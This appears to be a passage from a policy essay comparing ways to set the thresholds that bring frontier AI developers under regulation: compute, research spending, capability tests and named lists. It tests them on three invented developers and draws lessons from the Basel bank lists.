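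Compute is getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model's total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. A regulator with a few dozen staff could not examine that many carefully.

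Thresholds based on what a model can do avoid these problems, but if a dangerous test result brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to run the test. Having CAISI run the tests removes some of that incentive if the developer can't choose which models to submit.

### Three developers under five rules

The table below tests these approaches on three imaginary developers, with invented figures:

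- A new American laboratory has $30 million in revenue, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to spend $2 billion on AI research this year.
- A Chinese laboratory earns $800 million a year from AI, spends $400 million on research and trains with 6 × 10^25 operations.
- An established American developer trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and publishes the weights. A stranger then retrains a copy to remove its safeguards.

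| Rule | New laboratory | Chinese laboratory | Open-weight release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of names, as at Seoul | Outside until it is on the list | Outside until it is on the list | Covers the developer if it signed, but not the altered copy |
| $1 billion of research spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Covered | Outside | Covers the developer, but not the copy |
| Compute plus revenue or spending (Anthropic) | Covered | Covered on paper | Covers the developer, but not the copy |
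| 10^26 operations, plus rules for businesses that deploy models (Thomas) | Covered | Outside, but American businesses need clearance to deploy its models | Covers the developer and businesses that deploy the copy |
| 10^25 operations (the EU's AI Act) | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Covered if it offers the model in the EU | Covers the developer, but usually not the copy |

Every rule except the list of names covers the new laboratory, but small drafting changes can exclude it. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a draft House bill that sets a minimum of $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, with a second tier above $500 million. The new laboratory would be in neither tier.

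The Chinese laboratory is the hardest case for the American proposals. Anthropic's thresholds would include it, but an American agency would have trouble enforcing them abroad. Thomas would therefore bar cloud companies and other businesses within the agency's reach from providing a foreign model unless it met American rules. For open-weight models, the government would keep a register of versions that had passed its tests, and a business deploying one would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas doesn't specify how powerful a foreign model would have to be before these rules applied.

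This is the only approach in the table that covers altered copies, and it covers only some of them. Thomas argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That may be right for accidents and leaks of customer data, but it is less convincing for weapons and hacking, because someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital will run it privately and will not fill in a form.

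Bank lists are little help with open-weight models, because a regulator can always order a listed bank to change its business, but no order can control model weights once they are published.

### What AI lists could borrow

The Basel Committee's sample of at least 75 banks lets supervisors monitor banks below the cut-off for the list. For AI, if the main duties began at 10^26 operations, developers above 10^25 could report their training runs, research spending and safety test results each year. The forecast for the end of 2028 implies about 84 models between the two thresholds, and fewer companies, since most developers train several models. The EU's AI Office sent questions to more than 30 companies in August 2026, so a sample of that size is manageable.

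Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. The bank timetable is too slow to copy exactly, because two years pass between a bank's figures and the capital requirement based on them. Mistral had its first model five months after its founding. AI regulators could keep a fixed yearly review date but apply duties within weeks, and add a company between reviews if it passed a threshold.

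The Basel Committee publishes its thresholds so that banks can work out how their decisions would change their scores. By contrast, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 uses classified benchmarks to define the AI models it covers, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026). Keeping test questions about hacking secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But a government could still publish the level of compute or spending at which a company has to submit a model for testing.

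Companies can game published criteria, as the banks' behaviour in December shows. A developer can't undo a training run, so it would have to plan ahead, for instance by stopping just below 10^26 operations. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, a company that spent $950 million in each of two years would not be covered, but one that spent $1.1 billion in the first year and nothing in the second would be. Regulators could reduce this problem by averaging spending over several years, much as the Basel Committee proposed averaging banks' figures over the year, or by designating companies that were clearly avoiding the rule.

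Exit criteria would also make the lists more accurate by removing companies like Inflection and 01.AI. A company could leave the list after two years without training a frontier model, but it would keep its duties for models that customers still use.

AI thresholds should not copy the relative scores used for banks. If every bank doubled its business, every score would stay the same. A similar score for AI developers would not change if all their models became twice as good at hacking, though the danger would have grown. The Seoul definition of a frontier model has the same fault. An AI threshold should measure what a model can do, or at least how much compute and money went into it.

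The British government could make several of these changes without new powers. It could add entry criteria and a yearly review date to its web page for the Seoul commitments, and note which signatories have published a safety framework.

### What needs a law or an international body

The organizers of a voluntary list can ask non-signatories for data but can't make them answer, and the developers that refused would often be the ones regulators most wanted to hear from. Extra duties for the most dangerous firms, the AI equivalent of a capital surcharge, also need a law, because a company that finds the duties expensive can leave a voluntary scheme.

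National authorities, including China's, give the Financial Stability Board's list its legal force. That is the biggest difference from the AI lists of 2026, none of which includes a Chinese company. The Seoul text gave each company's home government a role but no obligations. If the G20 agreement that Britain wants followed the bank model, governments would promise to apply a common minimum standard to their own developers.

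Such a standard would be harder to check than the one for banks. HSBC publishes its exposures, but the most important AI tests concern weapons and hacking, and governments keep much of that work secret. Thomas points out that foreigners can't get the American security clearances needed for sensitive tests, and that Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Thomas says Google's long-term solution is for each country to test its own firms and accept other countries' approvals.

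The higher standard of proof for a supervisor that wants to lower its own bank's requirement would be useful for AI commitments. An AI version would require governments to show one another enough evidence for the others to be able to object, and the United States and China are far from doing that.

For the United States, Thomas proposes a body like FINRA, the industry organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Congress would have to make membership compulsory for every frontier developer and make the rules binding. The body's federal supervisor would set the membership threshold, because established companies would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

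Until then, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect them from antitrust claims while they write standards together. The government could also limit its purchases to companies that follow the standards. That might influence a supplier like Reflection, but not a company with nothing to sell, like Safe Superintelligence.
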